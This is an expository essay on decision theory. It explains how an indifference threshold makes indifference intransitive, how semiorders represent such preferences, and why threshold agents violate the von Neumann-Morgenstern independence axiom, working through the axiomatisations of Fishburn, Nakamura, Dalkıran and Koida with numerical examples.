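# Intransitive indifference in bounded agents and the limits of expected-utility models

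## Preference, indifference and the expected-utility theorem

Intransitive indifference means that an agent has no preference between A and B, and none between B and C, yet prefers A to C. It can arise when an agent compares options imprecisely, so that it misses each small difference but notices the larger difference they add up to. Economists have argued about this pattern since the 1930s, mostly in relation to human tastes. It matters to decision theory because the field's best-known theorem, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, assumes that it never occurs. The theorem sets out when an agent can be described as maximising expected utility, and people routinely describe consumers, firms and AI systems that way. The description may not fit a bounded agent, meaning one with limited time, memory, computation or precision.

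The standard illustration of intransitive indifference comes from Luce (1956), *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, in a passage that Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*. A person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, numbered 0 to 400. Cup 0 contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before it, so cup 400 contains five. Nobody can taste a hundredth of a cube, so the person is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the person would also be indifferent between cup 0 and cup 400, but they prefer cup 0.

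The only empirical premise of this thought experiment is that some difference in sweetness is too small to taste. If a hundredth of a cube seems too large a step, the steps can be single grains. For indifference to be transitive, the coffee drinker would have to taste the difference between at least one pair of neighbouring cups, however small the steps. Jamison and Lau (1973) likewise argue in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* that the usual assumptions about preference in economics generally imply virtually perfect powers of discrimination.

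An older example needs only three objects. Dalkıran (2021), in *Geçişsiz Kayıtsızlıklar* (Turkish for "Intransitive Indifferences"), credits it to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed in 1905 that a person may be able to tell a 12-gram weight from a 10-gram one but not tell either from an 11-gram one. Poincaré was writing about perception, but the example would also apply to preference if the weights were gold and the person could keep one.

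Both examples resemble the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, and yet a single grain is not a heap. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021), in *Unit representation of semiorders I*, also compare the coffee cups to the sorites. The coffee case is easier to handle because one can drop the assumption that indifference is transitive and see what mathematics remains, whereas the sorites depends on the meaning of "heap", about which philosophers still disagree.

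### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns choices between lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. It gives each outcome a non-negative probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Below, p, q, r and s stand for lotteries. Mixing two lotteries gives a third. If α is a number between 0 and 1, then αp + (1−α)q is the lottery in which one plays p with probability α and q otherwise.

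*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises the theorem for a program that checks proofs and includes a small example with three possible outcomes. Lottery p gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and lottery q gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A mixture of 60% p and 40% q therefore gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Write p ≻ q when the agent definitely ranks p above q. This is strict preference, and the other relations follow from it. Indifference, p ~ q, means that the agent strictly prefers neither to the other, whatever the reason. The weaker relation p ≽ q, "p is at least as good as q", means only that the agent does not strictly prefer q to p. The four axioms are:

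- Completeness: for any p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p (or both).
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is strictly worse than q.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. If p ≻ q, then αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r for every r and every α above 0, and likewise with ~ in place of ≻.

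The continuity axiom above is the usual version, with strict preference in its premise. Li's version, in both the prose and the code, has ≽ there instead, which allows q to be p itself. Some mixture of p with the worse lottery r would then have to be strictly preferred to p, which independence rules out. Taken literally, Li's axioms therefore hold only for an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries.

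Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least as high as that of q. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so the only changes allowed are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

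If Li's three outcomes have utilities of 10, 4 and 0, the expected utility of p is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and that of q is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2, so the agent prefers p. The mixture has an expected utility of 6.2, which equals 0.6 × 8.2 + 0.4 × 3.2. The independence axiom is the reason the expected utility of a mixture is always a weighted average of this kind.

To measure the utility of the middle outcome, one sets the best outcome at 10 and the worst at 0, then finds the chance of the best outcome (with the worst outcome otherwise) that the agent considers exactly as good as having the middle outcome for certain. Here that chance is 40 per cent, so the utility is 4. The procedure assumes that only one chance fits this description. But a person who cannot feel small differences in value might report indifference at every chance from 30 to 50 per cent. This person is indifferent between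 the middle outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the best outcome, and also between the middle outcome and a 50 per cent chance of it, even though the 50 per cent chance is plainly better than the 30 per cent chance. Measuring utility this way therefore runs into the same problem as the coffee example.

The function u summarises the agent's preferences, and the agent need not calculate expected utilities to have one. An agent that follows rules of thumb also has a utility function if its choices happen to fit the axioms. The theorem assumes the axioms, so the case that a rational agent ought to satisfy them has to come from elsewhere, usually from arguments that agents who violate them will lose money. An agent that violates an axiom may still have a good numerical description of some other kind.

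If we start from strict preference, the coffee drinker violates transitivity. Completeness holds automatically, because nobody strictly prefers p to q and q to p at once, so at least one of p ≽ q and q ≽ p is always true. But if A ~ B, B ~ C and A ≻ C, then C ≽ B and B ≽ A, so transitivity requires C ≽ A, which is false because the agent strictly prefers A to C. Li starts from ≽ instead, so one could record an undecided pair as a gap, with neither p ≽ q nor q ≽ p. The same agent would then violate completeness, which Li concedes is an idealisation. Two papers may therefore identify different axioms as violated and still agree about what the agent does.

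### Three reasons for having no strict preference

Indifference defined as the absence of strict preference covers different situations. Two options may be worth exactly the same to the agent, like two £10 notes. They may differ in value by less than the agent can detect, like neighbouring cups in Luce's row. Or the agent may judge them by conflicting standards, as when one job pays better, another is more interesting, and the agent has no settled rate for trading pay against interest. This last situation, incomparability, can persist even when the differences are very large.

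Distinguishing these reasons requires observing choices across many pairs, because in any single choice the agent might toss a coin, keep what it already has, or take the option on the left, whichever reason applies. Exact equality of value is transitive, so it could not produce the coffee example by itself. Undetected differences break transitivity in an orderly way, which the rest of this section describes. Conflicting standards also break it, but in a less orderly way, and they require different mathematics. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) models incomplete preferences over lotteries with a set of expected-utility functions instead of a single one.

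An imprecise agent can still have transitive indifference. Suppose it rounds the value of every option to the nearest whole number and then compares the rounded values exactly. Options worth 1.2, 0.6 and 0 become 1, 1 and 0, so the agent is indifferent between the first two and strictly prefers both to the last. Its indifference is transitive because "rounds to the same number" is a transitive relation. Intransitivity arises when the agent instead compares options pair by pair and ignores any gap below a certain size.

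### Semiorders

Luce gave the name "semiorder" to the preferences that this second habit produces. The axioms now in common use come from Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, who simplified Luce's. They concern strict preference alone, and they apply to options of any kind, not only lotteries. For all options x, y, z and w:

1. Never x ≻ x.
2. If x ≻ y and z ≻ w, then x ≻ w or z ≻ y.
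3. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ w or w ≻ z.

Suzuki calls the second axiom intervality and the third semitransitivity. Together with the first axiom, semitransitivity makes strict preference transitive. If x ≻ y ≻ z, setting w = z in the third axiom gives x ≻ z or z ≻ z, and the first axiom excludes z ≻ z, so x ≻ z. Indifference need not be transitive under these axioms.

To see why these are the right axioms, suppose the agent has a utility function u and a threshold k > 0, and strictly prefers x to y exactly when u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than k. If x ≻ y ≻ z, then u(x) exceeds u(z) by more than 2k. For any w, u(w) therefore cannot be within k of both u(x) and u(z), so x ≻ w or w ≻ z. For the second axiom, suppose x ≻ y and z ≻ w. Then u(x) − u(y) and u(z) − u(w) are both above k, so their sum is above 2k. That sum equals [u(x) − u(w)] + [u(z) − u(y)], so at least one of the bracketed differences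 is above k, which means x ≻ w or z ≻ y.

Luce's own formulation of semitransitivity, as Dalkıran gives it, is more intuitive. If x ≻ y ≻ z and z ~ w, then x ≻ w, so one step of indifference can never undo two steps of strict preference.

An agent with conflicting standards can violate semitransitivity. Suppose someone ranks one job above another only if it scores higher on both pay and interest. Jobs scoring (3, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 1) form a chain of strict preferences. A job scoring (4, 0) pays better than all three but is less interesting, so this person ranks it neither above nor below any of them. This violates semitransitivity, so no utility function with a constant threshold can reproduce the pattern. A violation in clean data is therefore evidence of something other than a uniform inability to see small differences.

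Scott and Suppes proved that the connection runs both ways when the number of options is finite. Strict preference over a finite set is a semiorder if and only if there are a utility function u and a threshold k above zero such that

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + k.

Indifference then means that two options' utilities differ by k or less. The size of k is arbitrary, since doubling every utility along with k changes no preference, and most authors set it to 1. If k were zero, indifference would again mean equal utilities, as in the ordinary theory.

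The smallest case of intransitive indifference has three options, A, B and C, with utilities 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and a threshold of k = 1. The gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 0.6, below the threshold, so A ~ B and B ~ C. The gap between A and C is 1.2, above the threshold, so A ≻ C. With a threshold of 0.5 the agent would strictly rank all three, and with a threshold of 1.5 it would be indifferent among them. Indifference is intransitive here only when the threshold lies between 0.6 and 1.2.

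Interval orders generalise semiorders by dropping semitransitivity and keeping the other two axioms; Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006) survey the representation theorems for both. Each option occupies an interval on a scale, and x ≻ y when x's interval lies entirely above y's. A semiorder can be represented with intervals of equal length, but an interval order may need intervals of different lengths, as when an agent has a precise idea of one option's worth and a vague idea of another's.

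### Recovering the ranking

An agent that is indifferent between A and B can still treat them differently when comparing each with C. These indirect comparisons give a finer ranking, called the trace. Bouyssou and Pirlot define x as ranking at least as high as y in the trace if x beats everything that y beats, and everything that beats x also beats y.

| Option | Utility (k = 1) | Beats | Loses to |
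|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | C | nothing |
| B | 0.6 | nothing | nothing |
| C | 0 | nothing | A |

A ranks at least as high as B in the trace because B beats nothing and nothing beats A. The reverse fails because A beats C and B does not, so A is strictly above B. Similarly, B ranks at least as high as C because C beats nothing and nothing beats B. The reverse fails because A beats C but not B, so B is strictly above C. The trace therefore recovers the full order A, B, C, even though the agent is indifferent between A and B and between B and C. The trace of any semiorder is complete and transitive.

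The Scott-Suppes proof merges options that behave identically in every comparison, orders the remaining options by the trace, and assigns them numbers from the bottom up, with k = 1. The lowest option gets 0, and any options indifferent to it get rising numbers below 1. Each later option must be more than 1 above every option it beats and at most 1 above every option to which it is indifferent. The semiorder axioms guarantee that such a number always exists. In the example, C gets 0, B can have 0.5, and A must be above 1 and no higher than 1.5, so 1.25 works. These numbers reproduce every preference, though they are not the utilities that generated the preferences.

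How much the trace recovers depends on what other options are available. In the coffee example, if the drinker notices a difference only when two cups are more than 50 places apart, he prefers cup 100 to cup 151 but is indifferent between cups 101 and 151. The trace therefore ranks cup 100 above cup 101. Every other neighbouring pair has a third cup that separates it in the same way, so the trace puts all 401 cups in a strict order. If the drinker notices only gaps of more than 250 places, he cannot tell cups 150 to 250 from any other cup, because they are too close to both ends of the row. The trace then leaves those 101 cups tied.

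This assumes a drinker who answers with perfect consistency. Cups 100 and 101 can be ranked only because this drinker never notices a gap of 50 places and always notices one of 51, whereas real perception has no such sharp threshold. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) explain in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* that psychologists conventionally define a just noticeable difference as the smallest increase that a person detects some fixed share of the time, typically 75 per cent. A different cut-off gives a different threshold for the same person. Luce knew this and intended semiorders as a non-statistical counterpart to the psychologists' concept. The simplification is sensible for proving theorems, but it means that one cannot expect a trace computed from a handful of noisy choices to match the agent's true ranking.

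The theorem also depends on the set of options being finite. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that it fails for countably infinite sets. Suppose there is an endless rising chain of strict preferences, and some further option a that is preferred to everything in the chain. Each step adds more than k to the utility, so the utilities increase without bound, and no number is left for a. Countably infinite sets therefore need an extra axiom that forbids such chains, and uncountable sets need further conditions. These conditions matter here because the lotteries over even two outcomes form an uncountable set, with one lottery for every probability between 0 and 1.

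### Utility that is almost cardinal

In textbook consumer theory, which has no lotteries, a utility function only ranks the options. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as utilities of 1,000, 2 and 1, so the sizes of the gaps mean nothing. Economists call such a function ordinal, and they call a utility function cardinal if the relative sizes of its gaps are meaningful. Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained a cardinal function by introducing risk, but an indifference threshold comes close to the same result without it.

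The three-option example shows how. With k = 1 again, A ≻ C means that any utility function that fits must put A more than 1 above C. Because A ~ B and B ~ C, it can put A at most 1 above B and B at most 1 above C. The indifferent pairs therefore limit the gap between A and C to 2, which rules out a gap of 1,000.

Argenziano and Gilboa state the general result that if u and v both represent the same semiorder with the same threshold k, then wherever u rises by k, v also rises by k. If x is between four and five thresholds above y, and y is between one and two above z, then every function that fits the preferences gives the same counts. It therefore makes sense to claim that x is better than y by more than y is better than z, and one can check the claim against choices between sure things.

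The word "almost" refers to the freedom that remains within a single threshold. With k = 1, the utilities 0, 0.5 and 1 can be changed to 0, 0.9 and 1, provided that 1.5 is changed to 1.9, 2.5 to 2.9, and so on up the scale. Gaps can therefore be measured only to within about one threshold. The result also requires a rich set of options, a condition that Argenziano and Gilboa put in a footnote and that deserves more prominence. If x ≻ y and these are the only options, the gap between them may be 1.1 thresholds or a thousand.

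A small threshold is therefore not a harmless departure from the standard theory. With enough options, any k above zero serves as a unit of measurement that fixes the sizes of the gaps to within a step. Rounding a small threshold down to zero for convenience removes that unit and leaves only the ranking.

The utility scale derived from thresholds may not match the one derived from lotteries. Someone might notice an extra £10 equally well at every level of wealth, which makes their threshold utility a straight line in money, and still turn down a fair bet, which makes their lottery utility a curve. Using a single function for both purposes requires a further assumption. Argenziano and Gilboa need an extra axiom of a different kind when they use each person's threshold as a common unit for comparing utility between people, a proposal they trace to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881.

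### From Armstrong to Fishburn

The economist W. E. Armstrong was among the first to argue that indifference is not always transitive. His 1939 example, which Bouyssou and Pirlot mention as a forerunner of the coffee cups, used bread and cheese. According to *A deviant development in choice theory*, a history of the idea, Armstrong drew on experimental psychology and was reacting against the "Ordinalist Revolution", which had reduced utility to a ranking. An indifference threshold does provide much more than a ranking.

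Luce's 1956 paper gave axioms and a representation for intransitive indifference. It let the just noticeable difference vary with the level of utility, and it also covered risk. In 1958, Scott and Suppes showed that one fixed threshold is enough for finite sets. By 1970 there was enough work for Peter Fishburn to write a survey, *Intransitive Indifference in Preference Theory*, which ranged from consumer preference and expected utility to qualitative probability and social choice.

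According to Dalkıran, Fishburn proved in 1968 that a semiorder over lotteries cannot both satisfy independence and have intransitive indifference. Fishburn could not determine which axioms, in place of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, characterise an agent that compares expected utilities and ignores any gap of k or less. Dalkıran, Dokumacı and Kara answered that question fifty years later in *Expected Scott-Suppes utility representation* (2018).

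## Theorems on lotteries: why a threshold breaks the independence axiom

Fishburn's 1968 theorem rules out intransitive indifference for any agent whose preferences over lotteries form a semiorder and satisfy independence. The proof is short.

Suppose that p ~ q and q ~ r, but p ≻ r. Let m be the lottery that gives p or r with equal probability. Mixing both sides of p ≻ r half and half with p leaves p unchanged and turns r into m, so independence gives p ≻ m. Mixing both sides with r instead gives m ≻ r. Since p ≻ m ≻ r, semitransitivity requires every other lottery to be strictly worse than p or strictly better than r. Therefore p ≻ q or q ≻ r, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is indifferent between q and each of the other two.

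This argument uses semitransitivity and the part of independence that concerns strict preference. It does not use continuity, so allowing intransitive indifference over lotteries requires giving up one of the other two conditions, not weakening continuity. An agent with conflicting standards can violate semitransitivity. If it ranks two lotteries only when one has both higher expected pay and higher expected interest, it satisfies independence in full, but its indifference is still intransitive. But an agent that merely misses small differences satisfies semitransitivity automatically, so a model of that agent must give up independence.

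The three options from the previous section, with utilities 1.2, 0.6 and 0 and a threshold of 1, show where the proof fails for such an agent. The half-and-half mixture of A and C has an expected utility of 0.6. Independence requires the agent to strictly prefer A to this mixture, but the agent does not notice the 0.6 gap between them.

If p ≻ r, repeated use of the independence axiom implies that the agent strictly prefers any larger chance of p (with r otherwise) to any smaller chance, however small the difference. Someone who prefers £100 to nothing must then prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of £100 to a 50 per cent chance, and the same holds if the chances differ only in the tenth decimal place. These small differences in probability play the same role as the small differences in sugar between neighbouring cups in Luce's coffee example.

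### What mixing does to a threshold

An agent follows threshold expected utility if it strictly prefers p to q exactly when the expected utility of p exceeds that of q by more than k. Write U(p) for the expected utility of p. The expected utility of a mixture is a weighted average, so when the agent compares two mixtures that share a third lottery r, the contribution of r cancels:

U(αp + (1−α)r) − U(αq + (1−α)r) = α[U(p) − U(q)].

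Suppose the threshold k is 1, p is worth 3 and q is worth 1.5. The gap of 1.5 exceeds k, so p ≻ q. Mixing each half and half with the same lottery r reduces the gap to 0.75, so the agent is indifferent between the mixtures, whatever r is worth. In general, a strict preference with a gap of D survives mixing only if the weight on the original lotteries exceeds k/D, which here is 1/1.5, or two thirds.

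Mixing two lotteries with a third can only shrink the gap in expected utility between them, so it never turns indifference into strict preference. A threshold agent therefore satisfies the part of the independence axiom that concerns indifference. It violates the part that concerns strict preference for every strict preference it has, because a small enough weight on the original two lotteries brings any gap below k.

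The converse of Fishburn's theorem is false. The rounding agent from the previous section has transitive indifference, yet it too violates independence. Lotteries worth 1.4 and 0.6 both round to 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. Mixing each half and half with a lottery worth 2 gives lotteries worth 1.7 and 1.3, which round to 2 and 1, so the agent now strictly prefers the first.

### Plans made before the choice arrives

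Violations of independence matter most when an agent plans ahead. Suppose the agent will choose between p and q, worth 3 and 1.5 as before, if a fair coin lands heads, and will get r if it lands tails. Before the toss, the plans to take p and to take q are half-and-half mixtures with r, and their values differ by 0.75. The agent is indifferent between the plans, so it might well sign a contract to take q. If the coin then lands heads, the gap is 1.5 and the agent strictly prefers p. It would switch to p if the contract didn't bind it to q.

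This is milder than the inconsistency people usually mean when they say that violating independence leads to bad planning. In the usual cases, an agent strictly prefers one plan beforehand and strictly prefers the opposite when the time comes. A threshold agent facing a choice like this one cannot reverse its preference in that way, because mixing shrinks the gap between the options without changing its sign.

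The effect is largest for unlikely events with high stakes. If the options in a choice differ in value by 50 units and k = 1, the agent is indifferent between plans for that choice whenever the chance of facing it is 2 per cent or less. Such an agent would care enormously about having an extinguisher during a fire, but while shopping a year earlier it might be indifferent between buying one and not buying one.

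Deciding early can hide a difference that would be obvious to a threshold agent later, but considering many decisions together can reveal differences that the agent would overlook one at a time. It therefore does not follow that the agent should leave all its decisions until the last moment. Suppose it faces a hundred possible emergencies, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening, and a plan for any one of them is worth 50 units if it happens. Each plan alone adds 0.5 to expected utility, which the agent ignores. Planning for all hundred adds 50, which it notices. Whether deciding early or considering decisions together matters more depends on how the agent groups its choices, which threshold expected utility does not specify.

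### Thresholds that vary

Fishburn's theorem ruled out full independence but left open what should replace it. Vincke (1980), in *Linear Utility Functions on Semiordered Mixture Spaces*, gave a partial answer. As Dalkıran describes it, Vincke characterised the semiorders over lotteries that have a linear utility function and a non-negative threshold that can vary from lottery to lottery. A linear utility function is one that gives each lottery its expected utility. Writing δ(q) for the threshold at q, the rule is

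p ≻ q exactly when U(p) > U(q) + δ(q).

For example, an agent might notice a difference only if it exceeds 10 per cent of the smaller value. It would then strictly prefer a lottery worth 2.5 to one worth 2, but be indifferent between lotteries worth 10.5 and 10.

This example also shows why Fishburn's question was harder than the one Scott and Suppes had answered. If the options involve no risk, one can replace each utility by its logarithm. A 10 per cent difference is then the same distance everywhere on the scale, so the threshold becomes constant. This fails for lotteries because the logarithm of an expected utility is not a weighted average of the logarithms of the outcomes' utilities. One can keep the linear utility and accept a threshold that varies, or make the threshold constant and lose linearity. Threshold expected utility requires a single linear function with a constant threshold,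 and some agents have no such function.

A varying threshold can also break the half of independence that a constant threshold respects, which is that mixing two lotteries with a third preserves indifference between them. Suppose the threshold is 3 for a lottery worth 0, falls by half a unit for each extra unit of utility, and reaches zero at 6. The agent is then indifferent between lotteries worth 3 and 0. If each is mixed half and half with a lottery worth 12, the mixtures are worth 7.5 and 6. Mixing has halved the gap to 1.5 but lowered the threshold to zero, so the agent now strictly prefers the first mixture.

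*Expected utility with an interval ordered structure* (Nakamura, 1988) starts from interval orders, which drop semitransitivity. It proves that an interval order over lotteries has a linear utility and a non-negative linear threshold if and only if it satisfies two independence axioms and a strong version of continuity. A lottery's threshold is then the weighted average of its outcomes' thresholds, just as its utility is the weighted average of their utilities.

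In Nakamura's model, the interval of a lottery q runs from U(q) to U(q) + δ(q), and mixing two lotteries averages the lower ends of their intervals and the upper ends separately. If a familiar outcome has the interval from 6 to 7 and an unfamiliar one has the interval from 2 to 8, an even chance of each has the interval from 4 to 7.5. Under this rule, mixing each of two indifferent lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion never creates a strict preference, so the example with the vanishing threshold cannot arise.

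Interval orders look promising because ordinary uncertainty about what a gamble is worth does not produce a semiorder. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, considers a 50–50 gamble between $0 and $1,000. It seems reasonable to be indifferent between the gamble and $367, and between the gamble and $366, while still preferring $367 to $366. This example seems to fit Fishburn's description of intransitive indifference as "the most innocuous failure of transitivity".

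The same person would presumably also find $365 hard to compare with the gamble. Then $367 ≻ $366 ≻ $365, and the person is indifferent between the gamble and each of the three amounts. That violates semitransitivity, so neither a constant threshold nor Vincke's variable one can describe this person. An interval order can, if the gamble has a wide interval and the sure amounts have narrow ones.

The threshold in Nakamura's theorem is linear, so a gamble's interval can never be wider than the widest interval among its prizes. The model therefore can't represent a person who knows precisely what $0 and $1,000 are worth and is vague only about the gamble between them. I suspect this is the usual situation, since the hard part of valuing a gamble is often weighing its prizes against each other.

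Some reasonable preferences are not even interval orders. In another of Fishburn's examples, a member of a planning board thinks $200,000 is the right budget for a playground. The member prefers $191,000 to $190,000 and $205,000 to $206,000, because the preferred sum is closer to $200,000. But the member finds it difficult to compare a budget that is too small with one that is too large, and is indifferent between $191,000 and $206,000 and between $190,000 and $205,000. In an interval order, the member would have to strictly prefer one budget to the other in at least one of these last two pairs.

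### A constant threshold at last

Nakamura also covered a special case in which the threshold is the same for every lottery. According to Dalkıran, who co-wrote the later solution, this did not settle Fishburn's problem, because Nakamura's axioms allow a threshold of zero, which gives ordinary expected utility, and because Nakamura did not rule out that one of the axioms follows from the others.

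Dalkıran, Dokumacı and Kara filled both gaps in *Expected Scott-Suppes utility representation*. They found axioms that hold exactly when the agent follows threshold expected utility with a constant k above zero, and showed that none of the axioms is redundant. In 2021, Yıldız's master's thesis, *Another characterization of expected Scott-Suppes Utility Representation*, and an article of the same title by Dalkıran and Yıldız gave a second set of axioms for the same preferences.

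A version of independence can survive Fishburn's proof if it is applied to the trace, the finer ranking that comes from comparing how two options fare against every third option. Koida (2021), in *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity*, reports that both Vincke and the 2018 paper do this. Their axiom states that if p and q tie in the trace, then their half-and-half mixtures with any r also tie in the trace.

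Two lotteries can be indifferent without tying in the trace, so the axiom does not restrict most of the pairs the agent is indifferent between. The trace of a semiorder is complete and transitive, so if it also satisfies independence and continuity, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives it a linear utility. Making the threshold positive and constant requires further conditions.

### Koida's axioms

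Koida reaches a constant threshold by a different route, with axioms about strict preference and indifference themselves. There are seven:

1. Strict preference is transitive, and no lottery is strictly preferred to itself.
2. Continuity: if a mixture of p and q is strictly better than r, it remains so after a small enough change in the proportions, and likewise if it is strictly worse. (Koida prints the "better" condition twice, evidently by mistake.)
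3. Irresolute independence: if p ≻ q, then mixing both with r in the same proportion never produces the opposite strict preference, although it may produce indifference. If p ~ q, the mixtures are also indifferent.
4. Strict preference convexity: if p ≻ q and p′ ≻ q′, then αp + (1−α)p′ ≻ αq + (1−α)q′.
5. Balanced indifference: if p ~ q, and an even mixture of p and p′ is the same lottery as an even mixture of q and q′, then p′ ~ q′.
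6. There is at least one strict preference.
7. Indifference convexity: if p ~ q and p′ ~ q, then every mixture of p and p′ is indifferent to q.

Koida's Theorem 5 states that an agent satisfies all seven conditions if and only if there are a utility function u and a constant k > 0 such that p ≻ q exactly when U(p) > U(q) + k. The function u is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as in the ordinary theorem. Koida derives the semiorder, whereas Vincke and the 2018 paper assume it.

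Irresolute independence allows mixing to turn a strict preference into indifference, as in the coin-toss example. Strict preference convexity restores part of the independence axiom. If p beats q by 1.5 and p′ beats q′ by 1.2, an even mixture of p and p′ beats an even mixture of q and q′ by 1.35, which is still above a threshold of 1. Mixing both sides with a common lottery can turn a strict preference into indifference because the common part contributes a gap of zero, but the preference survives if the other part of the mixture also contains a noticeable improvement. Koida notes that Fishburn and Nakamura also used strict preference convexity.

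Balanced indifference excludes thresholds that change with the level of utility. Whether the agent notices a change in probabilities may depend on the change but not on the starting point. The agent that notices only relative differences above 10 per cent violates this axiom. Suppose a prize is worth 20 and the alternative is worth nothing. The agent is indifferent between a 52.5 per cent chance of the prize and a 50 per cent chance, but it strictly prefers a 12.5 per cent chance to a 10 per cent chance, although the improvement is 2.5 percentage points in both cases. This agent satisfies the other six axioms, so balanced indifference does not follow from them.

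Indifference convexity rules out conflicting standards. Suppose the person who ranks jobs only when one is better on both pay and interest judges lotteries over jobs by their expected scores. That person cannot rank a job scoring (4, 0) or one scoring (0, 4) against one scoring (1, 1). But an even chance of the first two has expected scores of (2, 2), which beats (1, 1), so mixing two options that were each unranked against a third has produced one that is better than the third. This does not happen when the person only fails to notice small differences.

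These two conditions also explain why the proof works. Strict preference convexity means that the lotteries strictly better than q form a convex set, which contains every mixture of its members. Indifference convexity means that the lotteries indifferent to q do too. The border where two convex sets meet must be flat, so all the lotteries on it have equal expected utility. Balanced indifference then places the borders above and below q at the same distance from it, and makes that distance the same for every other lottery. Without indifference convexity, the threshold may depend on the direction in which p differs from q. The next section covers this more general model.

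Theorem 5 needs a correction. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser satisfies all seven axioms, because full independence implies the weaker conditions in the list. But that agent's threshold is zero, and no positive k can represent preferences that respond to arbitrarily small differences in expected utility. The axioms therefore give only k ≥ 0, the same shortcoming Dalkıran found in Nakamura's result. Requiring that mixing turn at least one strict preference into indifference would repair the theorem.

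### What an observer would have to check

Koida argues that these axioms are more compelling than independence for the trace, because one can observe preferences in choices but cannot observe a trace. I think this is mostly right. To establish that two lotteries tie in the trace, an observer would have to compare both with each of infinitely many other lotteries, whereas an instance of balanced indifference involves only two comparisons.

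Koida's approach makes the axioms easier to test, but they still rely heavily on indifference, which can't be identified from a single choice. An observer would need repeated choices or some way for the agent to report that it has no preference. Even then, the observer could run only some of the infinitely many possible tests.

With a positive threshold, both approaches lead to the same rule, so any agent that satisfies one set of axioms satisfies the other. The choice between them matters more for justification. Someone who thinks rationality requires independence can keep it for the trace and regard the threshold as a defect of perception. Koida's axioms, by contrast, describe only the agent's behaviour.

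Koida's proof also suggests a way to measure the threshold, k. Suppose an agent strictly prefers p to q and must choose between q and a mixture that gives p with probability α and q otherwise. The agent is indifferent until α passes k/D, where D is the gap in value between p and q, and then strictly prefers the mixture. For lotteries worth 3 and 1.5 and a threshold of 1, the switch comes at α = 2/3.

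This gives a test that requires no knowledge of the utilities. Suppose p ≻ q ≻ r. If the threshold k is constant, the reciprocal of each switching point equals the utility gap divided by k, so the reciprocals for p and q and for q and r must sum to the reciprocal for p and r. With k = 1 and lotteries worth 4, 2.5 and 0.5, the agent switches at 2/3 for p and q, at 1/2 for q and r, and at 2/7 for p and r. The reciprocals are 1.5, 2 and 3.5, and the first two sum to the third. If a real agent's reciprocals failed to add up by more than noise could explain, threshold expected utility would be the wrong model for it.

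### Bands of indifference

One can draw every lottery over three outcomes as a point in a triangle. The corners are the certain outcomes, and a point's position shows the probability of each outcome. For an expected-utility maximiser, equally good lotteries lie on a straight line, and all such lines are parallel. Dalkıran describes a threshold as thickening these lines.

With outcomes worth 10, 4 and 0 and a threshold of 1, an agent is indifferent between a lottery worth 3.2 and any lottery in the band between the lines for 2.2 and 4.2. For a lottery worth 4.2, the band has the same width and runs from 3.2 to 5.2.

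These bands overlap, which makes indifference intransitive. A lottery worth 3.7 lies in both bands. Lotteries worth 2.5 and 5 each lie in only one, and the agent strictly prefers the lottery worth 5 to the one worth 2.5. The rounding agent's triangle also has thick bands, but they sit side by side without overlapping. Its indifference is transitive because each lottery belongs to exactly one band.

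### The utility function that remains

A threshold agent has no exact von Neumann-Morgenstern representation, because that would require its indifference to be transitive and its strict preference between two lotteries to remain when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Neither condition holds for this agent.

Whenever the agent strictly prefers p to q, p still has the higher expected utility. A linear utility function therefore never reverses a strict preference, but it does predict strict preferences where the agent has none. Fishburn mentions earlier work by Robert Aumann, and some of his own, that axiomatised linear utilities with only this one-way property.

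However, the one-way property is too weak to identify the utilities. If the outcomes are worth 10, 4 and 0 and k = 1, changing the middle utility to any number from 3 to 5 still gets the direction of every strict preference right. The same problem arose in the previous section, where a person reported indifference between the middle outcome and every chance of the best outcome from 30 to 50 per cent.

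If the threshold is constant, the interval extends equally far in both directions, so the utility is at its midpoint, 4. For the agent that notices only differences above 10 per cent, the interval runs from about 3.64 to 4.4, and its midpoint is slightly above 4. The procedure therefore relies on the threshold being constant.

The trace of a threshold agent gives the full expected-utility ranking if the best and worst outcomes are more than two thresholds apart. If they are closer, some lotteries in the middle of the scale remain tied, as with the coffee cups. The condition is easy to meet when the stakes are large, but in a narrow range of outcomes, a threshold that looked negligible elsewhere can hide much of the ranking.

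In a single choice from a finite menu, the agent falls short of the best available expected utility by at most k, provided it never takes an option when it strictly prefers another on the menu.

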